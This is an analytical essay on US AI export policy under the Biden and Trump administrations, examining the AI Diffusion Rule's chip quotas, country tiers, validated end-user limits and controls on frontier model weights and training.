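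The condition restricts who holds the models but does not determine who benefits from them. BIS could sincerely want a clinic in Ghana to use an American model to read X-rays and still not want anyone in Ghana to hold the weights. Its statement about global benefits is therefore consistent with keeping control in very few hands.

### Vance in Paris and the reasons for dropping the rule

The Trump administration gave its first major account of its AI policy at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Vice President Vance said in *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide". He wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for countries and businesses "as they expand their own use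 of AI".

Vance offered foreigners the use of American AI, but said the administration would ensure that "the most powerful AI systems are built in the US", with chips designed and manufactured by Americans, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration declares 'most powerful' AI chips will be built in America*. Unlike Sullivan, he left no room in this statement for close allies to host frontier training. His aim for chips was ambitious because American companies depended on factories in Taiwan.

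Vance's audience included several European Union leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025), and he criticized their regulation of American technology companies. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). The leaders there had little reason to welcome the news that the most powerful AI systems would be American, so telling them this is fairly good evidence that he meant it, though he was also speaking to voters at home. His remarks also show that he wanted other governments to have less say over American AI companies, even within their own countries.

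Three months later the administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, although the announcement's legal effect was later disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have hampered American innovation and "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

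Neither reason commits the government to sharing more. The first concerns costs to American companies. The second is an objection to ranking friendly countries publicly, and a government could make the same distinctions privately, one license at a time. Poland would gain a great deal from the end of its quota if nothing replaced it, but BIS announced in the same release that it would issue a replacement.

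Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries". BIS did not define "trusted", so a country would have to ask whether it qualified. The Biden administration had used similar language, but it had also published a list of countries and a set of security standards, so a government could see how it would be treated.

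BIS also issued guidance about Chinese chips that day, and a later change in its wording shows the risk of relying on early versions of official statements. Nextgov reported that, according to the guidance, using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS then published an updated press release. The 'updated version uses milder wording, alerting companies to "the risks of using" Chinese chips. Even this wording discourages foreign buyers from choosing the main alternative to American hardware.

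### The AI Action Plan and the November 2026 release

In July 2025 the White House published its general strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military advantages. Exports help win such a race because each foreign customer who builds on American chips and models makes the American ecosystem larger. On the same day President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and applications sold together.

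This is a stronger reason to expect wide sharing than a general promise of benefits, since the United States would lose influence by refusing to sell. But it is a reason to share only products, because customers who helped set the standards, or who used American chips to develop successful rivals, would weaken the advantage the plan was supposed to secure.

Official texts differ on the role of allies. The White House's *AI Action Plan* says that "the United States and its allies" must win the AI race, while the government's web page for the plan says that "our Nation will win". The web page is a short public summary, so the difference may mean little. But it does show that a single mention of allies is not enough to establish that officials planned to share leadership with them.

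By November 2026 the administration was restricting remote access to advanced chips, which Biden's officials had also worried about. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new controls on people who rent these chips over the internet from data centers in third countries. In it, BIS described the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security.

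"Adoption" is narrower than "development", and "legitimate commercial purposes" would not obviously cover a government that wanted its own leading model for strategic reasons. BIS did not mention in this release that the new rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. An agency rarely credits other parts of the government for its rules, and this statement makes it harder to treat the release's wording as BIS's own view.

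### Use without control

The two administrations spoke to different audiences and offered different things, as the table shows.

| Statement | Main audience | What foreigners would get | What the United States would keep or require |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | UN members, especially developing countries | Help with using and developing AI, and a part in talks on governance | Freedom to refuse technology transfer |
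| State Department partnership, September 2024 | Developing countries and American companies | Model access, cloud credits and training for people | Company ownership of most of the models and machines |
| White House memorandum, October 2024 | Federal agencies | Access to AI's benefits, and joint national security projects for a few allies | The best computing facilities and secure model weights |
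| White House fact sheet, January 2025 | Companies, Congress and foreign governments | Chips within limits, and American AI services | Frontier training, with security conditions on buyers |
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | European leaders and American voters | Use of American AI as partners | Construction of the most powerful systems |
| Bureau of Industry and Security release, May 2025 | American companies and countries in the second tier | Technology for "trusted" countries | The power to decide who is trusted |
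| White House action plan, July 2025 | The American public and industry | American technology for export | Dominance and the power to set standards |
| Bureau of Industry and Security release, November 2026 | Companies that sell or rent out chips | Commercial use | Control over who can rent advanced chips |

The two administrations differed most clearly in how they justified sharing AI. Biden's officials spoke often about poverty, inequality and international rules, at least until January 2025, when they put security and American leadership first. Trump's officials spoke about markets and winning. A poor country arguing for access to AI could find some support in what Blinken said, but very little in Trump's action plan.

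The Biden and Trump administrations also disagreed about how much say other countries should have. Biden's officials promised other countries a voice in setting international norms and endorsed a UN text that supported this. The offer was limited, because taking part in talks on AI principles gives a country no vote on American export licenses or on what American companies build. Trump's officials expected the country with the largest AI industry to set the standards, and Vance objected when foreign governments tried to regulate American companies.

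The two administrations were much closer on control of the technology. Brainard, Sullivan and Vance all said that the United States should lead in the most advanced AI, and Sullivan and Vance said it should host the training or construction of the leading systems. Both administrations wanted the rest of the world to use American technology. Neither offered foreign governments ownership of leading closed-weight models or a share of the revenue from them.

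Officials of both parties said publicly, to foreigners as well as Americans, that they wanted to keep leading AI development in American hands, so critics did not invent this aim. It is unclear from the statements how strictly they would limit AI development abroad to achieve it. An official who wants to keep the lead might accept a few large data centers in Poland or the Gulf, or refuse them all, and could use the same words in either case.

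## Legal text: who could buy how many chips

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan wanted frontier training to stay in the United States and close allies, while BIS promised large clusters of chips to secure buyers elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule turned both goals into numerical limits. BIS never enforced these limits, but they would have bound exporters, so they are more precise evidence than any speech of how much computing power the Biden administration was willing to let each country have.

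### The worldwide license requirement

The rule required a license to send an advanced chip to any country, with exceptions. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. Sellers could send gaming chips anywhere outside the third tier without a license.

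The H100, with a TPP of 15,824, is well above the threshold. Dividing the rule's main limits by this number gives almost exactly round numbers of chips. The limits for approved foreign data center owners, for example, come to 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 H100s in the four quarters of 2025. Officials probably chose a number of H100s and then converted it into TPP. A buyer of newer chips would get fewer of them, because a chip with twice the TPP counts twice as much toward the limit.

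The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that it wanted a license requirement even for countries with little smuggling because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy chips. A worldwide requirement would also show officials where chips were and who was using them. This is a good security reason for making every buyer identify itself, but it does not explain why a buyer that had done so, and had shown that its data center was safe, should still face a limit on how many chips it could buy.

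### The 18 destinations with nearly free access

The first tier consisted of the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries: the United Kingdom, Norway, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. A buyer in one of these places needed no license if it and its ultimate parent company were also headquartered in the first tier.

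The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to anyone outside the first tier without permission, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS this certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) concludes that these destinations faced "effectively no export restrictions".

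BIS added a condition a day after publishing the rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), some chips now qualified only if BIS had approved or provisionally authorized their designer. The aim was to stop factories from making restricted chips for designers who had misreported what they were ordering.

The list left out Poland, Switzerland, Portugal, Israel, Singapore and India. It included only 10 of the 27 EU members and, counting the United States, 13 of the 32 NATO members, so belonging to an American alliance was not enough to make the list. It was not required either, since Ireland is militarily neutral and was included.

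BIS gave two criteria for the list. The government had to have measures to prevent diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. When BIS justified the same list for model weights a few pages later, it instead described the second criterion as an ecosystem for activities with "significant economic benefits".

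If Portugal failed the first criterion, its place in the second tier supports the security reading. If it failed the second, officials were choosing partners partly for what their AI industries could contribute, which is closer to the concentration reading. BIS published no assessment of any country, so nobody outside the government can tell which criterion Portugal failed. Diversion is a plausible worry for Singapore, a major shipping hub, but less obviously so for Switzerland.

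### Small orders

BIS created several ways for buyers in every country outside the first and third tiers to get chips. The simplest was an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS said this was well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models.

Several conditions made it hard to combine small orders into a large one:

- The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a business could not multiply its allowance by buying through subsidiaries.
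- The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and the exception did not cover moving the chips to a new owner within the country.
- The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, counting purchases from all sellers.
- The seller had to notify BIS before sending any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

BIS counted only licensed chips toward a country's quota, so these orders did not use it up. Thirty unrelated companies could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year, for a total of 51,000, which is more than the country's three-year quota. BIS was therefore much less concerned about how many chips were in a country than about how many any one owner had.

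The White House claimed that the rule "streamlines licensing hurdles for both large and small chip orders". For small orders, this was true in Saudi Arabia, where buyers had needed a license since 2023, but not in Poland, where buyers had needed neither a license nor a certificate.

### Country quotas

A second-tier buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year could apply for a license. BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval until the country had used up its quota of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the quota.

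The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a purchase order with each license application and generally would not license more chips than the order listed. This made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's quota for chips it might never buy. BIS also set up a public dashboard showing how much of each quota remained.

Once a country reached its quota, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial", which Perkins Coie takes to mean that BIS would refuse them. The standard for China was a "presumption of denial", which in principle allows exceptions. On paper, a Swiss company that applied after Switzerland had reached its quota therefore faced a stricter standard than a Chinese company did. In practice the Swiss company was much better off, because it had other ways to get chips and the Chinese company had almost none.

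Every country had the same quota, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Malta, with about half a million. A uniform quota makes more sense as a way to stop any country from building a very large cluster without special approval than as a way to meet the needs of each country's hospitals and businesses, since India would have needed a larger one. BIS wrote that the quotas would limit diversion and "encourage" companies to qualify for validated status, so it partly meant them as pressure to accept American security conditions.

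### Doubling a quota

BIS could as much as double a country's quota, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), if that country's government gave the United States assurances. BIS would then add the country to a second published list, which was empty when the rule came out.

The regulation required a commitment to protect advanced chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". It did not mention clean energy, which the White House had included in its description of the offer. Negotiators might still have asked for more, because the regulation did not list the assurances and BIS did not have to grant an increase.

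A company could start this process itself. BIS told applicants who wanted to exceed a quota to include contact details for the foreign officials the US government should negotiate with. A data center developer could so have brought its own government into negotiations, which gave the United States bargaining power even where it had not opened talks.

A country with good export enforcement could work toward a second 49,900 chips, but the increase would not have moved it into the first tier, which had unlimited access. BIS published no procedure for joining that tier, although it could have amended the list of first-tier countries at any time.

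### National validated end users

The largest allowances for second-tier companies came with approval as a national validated end user. An approved company could import chips without a license for each shipment, up to a limit that rose over time. The limit covered all the advanced chips the company had installed in one country under its approval.

| Period | Limit (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
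|---|---:|---:|
| January to March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April to June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October to December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

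These chips did not count toward the country's quota, and several companies could hold approvals in the same country. Three approved companies in the United Arab Emirates could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, more than 19 times the country's ordinary quota of about 50,000. A company could also apply separately in several countries and get the full limit in each. BIS could therefore have allowed far more chips per country under the rule than the ordinary quota suggests.

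The Bureau of Industry and Security said it estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models in each period, then set the limits "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The limits would have applied even to an approved company that had met every security standard.

This is some of the best evidence in the rule for the concentration reading. If BIS had wanted only to stop theft and smuggling, a foreign data center that met the standards should have faced no limit on size, or the same limit as an American-owned one. Officials could reply that no standards are perfect, and BIS did write that exports carried some risk "even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls, and that the risk might be greatest at the frontier. But that would also be a reason to limit clusters in Germany, which BIS did not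 do.

BIS also argued that a delay would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. On that argument, a year's delay has some value even if nobody steals anything. This is a safety reason for concentration, although the chip provisions did not require American companies to use the year for safety work.

### Universal validated end users

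Companies headquartered in the first tier could apply for a better status. A universal validated end user could build data centers anywhere outside the third tier under one approval, with no fixed limit on its total number of chips. BIS instead limited where the company could put them, as a share of all the AI computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the first tier.
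- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside the first tier.
- An American company could have no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

An American cloud company that owned one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, with at most 70,000 (7 percent) in any one country. Using the full second-tier allowance would have required building in at least four countries, since three could hold only 210,000.

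The 7 percent limit on American companies could be stricter than the limit on a foreign competitor. By 2027 a national validated end user could have 320,000 H100s in its country. An American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to put that many in the same country. This counts against a simple version of the commerce reading, in which the rule let American cloud companies take over foreign markets. They could enter many markets quickly, but the rule limited how large they could become in each.

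Applicants for universal status had better terms in other ways. BIS planned to decide their complete applications within 30 days and said it would add no requirements beyond the published ones. It set no such deadline for national applications and could add conditions depending on the location. National applicants also had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals sent to nearby servers. Universal status was open to British, Japanese and other first-tier companies as well as American ones.

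Universal users did not need a license, but they had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could respond by requiring a license or adding conditions.

### Conditions for validated status

A company seeking either status had to accept a long list of conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in a supplement to the regulation, many of them concerning China. The company had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in the third tier, or on equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission had listed as security threats. It also had to follow American restrictions on investing in sensitive Chinese technology, even if neither the company nor its owners were American.

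BIS would check the company's owners and finances for Chinese influence. The company could have no ties, including joint research, to certain foreign military and intelligence organizations. It had to report stakes held by investors from third-tier countries, except very small stakes in companies listed on first-tier stock exchanges.

Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rooms at the core of the data center could not have windows. The company needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes or less. It also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which addresses the fear that a host government might take over a data center.

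The company had to report twice a year how many advanced chips it had at each facility. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them. It also needed a plan for protecting chips in transit and disposing of old ones.

Finally, an applicant needed a credible plan to respect human rights, or a record of doing so. It could not let anyone use its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive collection of genetic data or other repression of democracy. These conditions covered abuses in any country, so their purpose went beyond keeping technology from China. They would have mattered most in countries where the government was a likely customer.

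Most of the conditions fit the security reading well. They dealt with specific ways chips could be stolen, smuggled or misused, and a company could meet them by spending money and changing suppliers. They also had a commercial effect, because a company that gave up Chinese AI chips would have had to buy almost all its advanced chips from American designers. BIS did not, however, require it to use American models or cloud services.

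### A Polish company's options

A Polish-owned company that wants H100s for a data center in Warsaw could have imported any number without a license until 14 May 2025, and chips already on their way on 15 May could still have arrived as late as 16 June. The table applies if the company orders later and BIS enforces the rule as written.

| H100s wanted | TPP | Route | Earliest date |
|---|---:|---|---|
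| 1,500 | 23.7 million | Small-order exception | 15 May 2025 |
| 30,000 | 474.7 million | License within Poland's quota | When BIS approves the application, after 15 May 2025 |
| 90,000 | 1,424.2 million | Approval as a national validated end user | 1 October 2025 |

To buy 1,500 chips, the company signs a certificate and the seller notifies BIS, after which the chips can ship. The company can buy about 200 more that year in the same way, and the allowance resets in January.

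An order for 30,000 chips is too large for the exception but would use only 60 percent of Poland's quota. BIS would presumably approve the order unless other Polish buyers had already used too much of the quota. That would leave about 19,900 licensed chips for the rest of the country until the end of 2027, not counting small orders and chips for validated users.

The company's 90,000 chips exceed Poland's quota. As a national validated end user, it could have installed 60,000 by the end of June 2025 and 80,000 by the end of September, but not all 90,000 until 1 October. It would first have had to apply, pass a review by several US agencies and probably wait for an agreement between Washington and Warsaw. It could have started before meeting the strictest security standards, provided it certified that it would meet them by 15 January 2026.

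The Polish government might instead have negotiated a doubled quota, which would have covered an order for 90,000 chips and left about 9,800 for everyone else in Poland. In principle this could have happened before October, but BIS set no timetable for such agreements.

A German-owned company that wanted 90,000 H100s for a data center in Berlin could have signed the first-tier certificate and bought them immediately. An American company with universal status could have put 90,000 H100s in Warsaw only if it owned about 1.3 million worldwide.

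### Headquarters and the American share

The Polish company could not have avoided these limits by building in Berlin, because the first-tier exception depended on the owner's headquarters as well as the location of the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the original headquarters test of November 2023, which singled out only companies from Macau and countries under an arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule went much further, giving the best terms only to companies from 19 places.

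This change is hard to explain by the risk of smuggling alone. A company that moved its headquarters and data center from Warsaw to London could have bought unlimited chips without windowless server rooms, annual security assessments or twice-yearly reports. If it stayed in Warsaw and met all of those standards, it would still have been limited to 320,000 chips. If BIS expected British authorities to catch problems that Polish authorities might miss, the limit should have depended on the quality of Polish enforcement, but the regulation gave Poland no way to prove that quality.

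The requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power at home is stronger evidence that location mattered for its own sake. It limited what they could build even in Britain and Japan, which BIS considered low-risk. A company with 40 percent of its chips in the United States and 60 percent in Britain would have violated the requirement without sending any chips to a risky country. BIS did not apply this requirement to companies from allied countries, so a French company with universal status could have kept all its chips in France.

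However, the requirement had limited practical force because it applied only to American companies that wanted universal status. A company that built abroad only in the first tier could have used the ordinary exception, which set no minimum share at home. Many of the companies that wanted universal status probably already met the requirement. It is therefore better evidence that officials wanted to prevent a future move abroad than that they wanted to bring chips back.

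### Decisions left to officials

Some of the most important terms would have depended on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the rule. In one passage, BIS made an agreement between the United States and the host government a condition for national validated end users. In another, it wrote only that the United States "may" seek assurances before approving one. If an agreement was compulsory, Washington could have blocked every large locally owned data center in a country by declining to sign. Either government could also have withdrawn from an agreement later, and BIS could then have revoked the approvals that depended on it.

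It was also unclear who could apply for national status. Perkins Coie reads it as open to companies from any country outside the third tier, while Morrison Foerster describes it as a route for companies not eligible for universal status. If Perkins Coie is right, an American company might have avoided the requirement to keep half of its chips in the United States by seeking national approvals in a few countries instead.

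Two of the licensing policies also overlapped. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a presumption of approval to companies headquartered in first-tier countries, but applied quotas to chips going to second-tier countries. An American company without universal status that wanted to install 60,000 H100s in Portugal would have come under both policies. BIS wrote in its published answers that chips licensed to a company without validated status would count toward the host country's quota, which suggests that it would have refused part of the order. The regulation was also unclear about a Polish company building in Germany.

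BIS did not say how it would divide a quota among competing buyers in the same country. If it approved applications in the order they arrived, one well-financed company could have taken a country's entire quota for three years. The host government had no formal say in which companies got the chips, though officials described the arrangement as a partnership.

BIS set figures for the limits only through 2027 because technology and security needs were changing. It said it would review the limits every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Officials could have raised them quickly as chips improved, which would have narrowed the gap between the second tier and the frontier. They could also have kept every approved foreign company a year behind for as long as the rule lasted.

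## Legal text: who could train, hold and use the most advanced models

A company that could not get enough chips to train a leading model might try to obtain a copy of someone else's. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore controlled model weights as well as chips, under a new classification called 4E091. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the first export control classification for AI model weights. BIS removed the classification in November 2026.

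The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the preamble that it chose to control a model's weights because they take thousands of advanced chips and months of work to produce, and a model without them gives meaningless answers. It said that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

### Counting operations

Classification 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because models of the same design generally improve with more compute. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The agency set the threshold at 10^26 because smaller models were already in data centers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

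BIS gave exporters a way to count. In training, a model first computes an output from each piece of data and then works backward to adjust its parameters. In BIS's simple example, a network with N parameters needs 2N operations for the first step and 4N for the second. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

operations = 6 × N × D.

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion pieces of data (for a language model, mostly fragments of words) would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the rule's threshold of 10^26.

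Developers sometimes had to count another model's training too. A company can train a new model on text that a stronger model generated, which cheaply passes on some of the stronger model's ability. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished text from one such model, the company had to add the operations that generated the text to its count. If the stronger model's weights were also unpublished, the company had to add the operations used to train that model as well.

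Suppose a company trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, half of them on text from its own closed model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so 4E091 would cover the new model.

### Open-weight models and the moving threshold

BIS exempted published weights, so an American company could publish a model of any size worldwide, including in China, but would need a license to send the same weights privately to a bank in Poland.

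When it issued the rule, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open models, which let small research groups study safety and had let small companies build leading translation tools. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

The exemption may also reflect legal limits. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that constitutional protection for code as speech makes it hard to restrict publication. If officials expected to lose in court, the exemption is weaker evidence that they wanted to share.

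Open-weight models also determined which closed models BIS controlled. Let R be the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. A closed model was covered only if its training took at least

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and R.

*The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". Better algorithms could not bring R back down. The table follows two hypothetical closed models, A and B, which took 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations to train.

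| Event | R | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| The rule takes effect | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| A developer publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free | Covered |
| Researchers publish a method that could match it with half as many | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free | Covered |
| A developer publishes a model that would take 8 × 10^26 to match | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | Free | Free |

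The published model did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have ended American controls on Model A by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. This fits the security reading, but the test compared models by training operations rather than ability. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same amount of computing. A developer with such methods might use fewer than R operations to train a model that was better than any open one, and 4E091 would not have covered it.

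A company could also train an open-weight model further and keep the result private. The result stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of R, whichever was higher. With R at 3 × 10^26, the allowance would be 7.5 × 10^25. (The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the classification itself uses 2.5 × 10^25.)

BIS expected increasingly powerful models to become available from foreign sources, and wanted frontier models to spread in a "structured, staged manner". In the preamble, it cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA. NTIA treated the abilities of closed models as a good indicator of what open models could later do.

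If open models kept improving, BIS would have controlled each generation of closed models for a limited time. If developers stopped publishing strong models, the threshold would have stayed the same and 4E091 would have covered more and more closed models. How much the United States shared would therefore have depended partly on what private companies, some of them foreign, decided to publish.

### Who could receive weights

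An exporter needed a license to send covered weights to any country, unless the license exception for the first tier applied. To qualify for the exception, the recipient and its ultimate parent company both had to be headquartered in the first tier. Such a company could keep the weights in any secure facility outside the third tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security would review license applications for recipients headquartered outside the first tier with a presumption of denial.

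BIS was much stricter with model weights than with chips. It offered no small-order exception, no country quota and no route through validated status. A Polish company approved as a national validated end user could have installed 320,000 H100s by 2027, but BIS would still have presumptively refused it a covered model to run on them. The conditions for validated users likewise allowed covered weights to be stored outside the first tier only in secure facilities that a first-tier company owned or operated.

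A presumption of denial allows exceptions, but BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how often it would have made them.

Besides guards and windowless rooms, the security conditions for weights required the company to store them on machines that no other organization used and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one for answering questions.

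For a 1,000-gigabyte model, six months works out to about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 English words, per second. A busy chatbot could easily send out more than that, so its operator would have needed the narrow interface.

American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, but BIS exempted permanent employees of first-tier companies from the new license requirement for weights. For example, a Polish engineer at an American company could work directly with weights that a Polish company would probably not be allowed to have.

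### Who could train a covered model

BIS did not ban training abroad in general. It restricted training mainly through the conditions it placed on data center owners and cloud companies.

Validated end users, including American companies, could not train any part of a covered model outside the first tier without permission. An American cloud company that owned a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Warsaw, but it would have needed permission to use them for any part of such a training run.

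Validated users also could not rent out computing power to companies headquartered outside the first tier for training covered models, wherever the chips were. A validated American provider would have needed permission to train a Polish developer's model in Virginia. The certificate for first-tier chip buyers included the same restriction.

For other cloud companies, BIS added Red Flag 28 to its published list of signs that a customer may be planning to break export rules. It applied when a provider helped train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the first tier.

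The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary that rents chips in the United States to train a model. The provider gives the weights to the subsidiary, which could then send them to its parent abroad. If the subsidiary did so without a license, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A Polish developer could therefore have trained a model in Virginia with an unvalidated provider, as long as the weights stayed in the United States.

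Validated users had more freedom to fine-tune, meaning to train a finished model further for a particular purpose. They could do this outside the first tier using up to 25 percent of the operations in the original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that is 5 × 10^25, which would take 20,000 H100s about 29 days at full theoretical speed. This is enough to change a model substantially, for example by making it much better in a local language.

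The regulation did not forbid a Polish company without validated status to train a covered model at home, though BIS could have attached conditions to the company's chip license. The company could have applied for 30,000 H100s under Poland's quota. At full theoretical speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days. BIS wrote that the quotas would let second-tier buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier", so it may have expected frontier models to require larger clusters.

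The Polish company would also have had trouble selling copies of the model. Because the company would have trained it on controlled chips, the weights would have fallen under American export law. Fine-tuning the model, compressing it or training it further on uncontrolled chips would not have changed that. Sending the weights to a Czech hospital, or even to another Polish company, would have required an American license, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. The company could still have published the weights or let customers use the model over the internet.

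### What stayed open

BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers. It also left companies free to rent chips for inference. A Kenyan business, for example, could use the most advanced American models or rent chips to run an open-weight model.

BIS promised validated users that it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The promise protected data centers abroad from being treated worse than American ones, but it did not give foreign customers a right to use American AI. Developers could still refuse a customer, and the government could restrict access later, as it did for two models in June 2026 and for some customers renting chips that November.

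### Using, hosting, owning and training

The rule treated using, hosting, owning and developing a model differently. A user sends questions to a model and receives answers. A host country has the weights on machines within its borders, though a foreign company may control them. An owner here means a company that holds the weights and can run, copy and alter the model. A developer trains a new model. The table shows what the rule allowed for covered closed-weight models.

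| Activity | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model over the internet | No new restrictions | No new restrictions | No new restrictions |
| Hosting the weights | Allowed for first-tier companies | Allowed in secure facilities that first-tier companies own or operate | License exception unavailable |
| Owning a copy from abroad | Allowed for local companies, with secure storage | Presumption of denial for local companies | Presumption of denial for local companies |
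| Training a model | Allowed for first-tier companies | Validated users need permission, but no general ban | Advanced chips in effect barred |

BIS thus placed the fewest restrictions on use and the most on activities that would let a country's own companies control a model. This suggests that it wanted to share the use of advanced models but reserve their production. However, production was open to 19 places, so a French company, for example, could train a covered model at home without American permission. Developers everywhere could also download and improve open-weight models, some of which might be close to the frontier.

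BIS wrote in the preamble that the full benefits of advanced AI would be "impossible to realize" unless approved foreign organizations could obtain many chips or the models themselves, rather than only online access. Those organizations might find uses that American companies would miss. Yet BIS offered second-tier companies a limited number of chips and presumptively refused them the best closed models. Officials therefore knew that other countries would lose some of AI's benefits under this policy, and that the United States probably would too.

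Fear of theft could justify much of this even if BIS had no wish to keep production in a few countries. BIS warned that if a terrorist group obtained a model's weights, it could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. That risk would be a reason to let people send questions to a model while keeping its weights in very few places. Fear of theft also helps explain why BIS stopped controlling closed models once open ones had caught up.

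The risk of theft is a weaker explanation for the training restrictions. An American company could store finished weights in a secure data center in Warsaw but needed permission to train a covered model there. A thief could steal the same weights whether the model had been trained there or only stored there. Training might also expose secret methods, but BIS required validated data centers to protect those as carefully as the weights.

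The fine-tuning limit raises the same problem. A model fine-tuned with 20 percent of the original operations is no less attractive to thieves than one fine-tuned with 30 percent, but only the second needed permission. The limit makes sense as a way to stop companies from doing most of a model's training outside the first tier and calling it fine-tuning, but that assumes BIS had a reason other than preventing theft for wanting the training done in the first tier.

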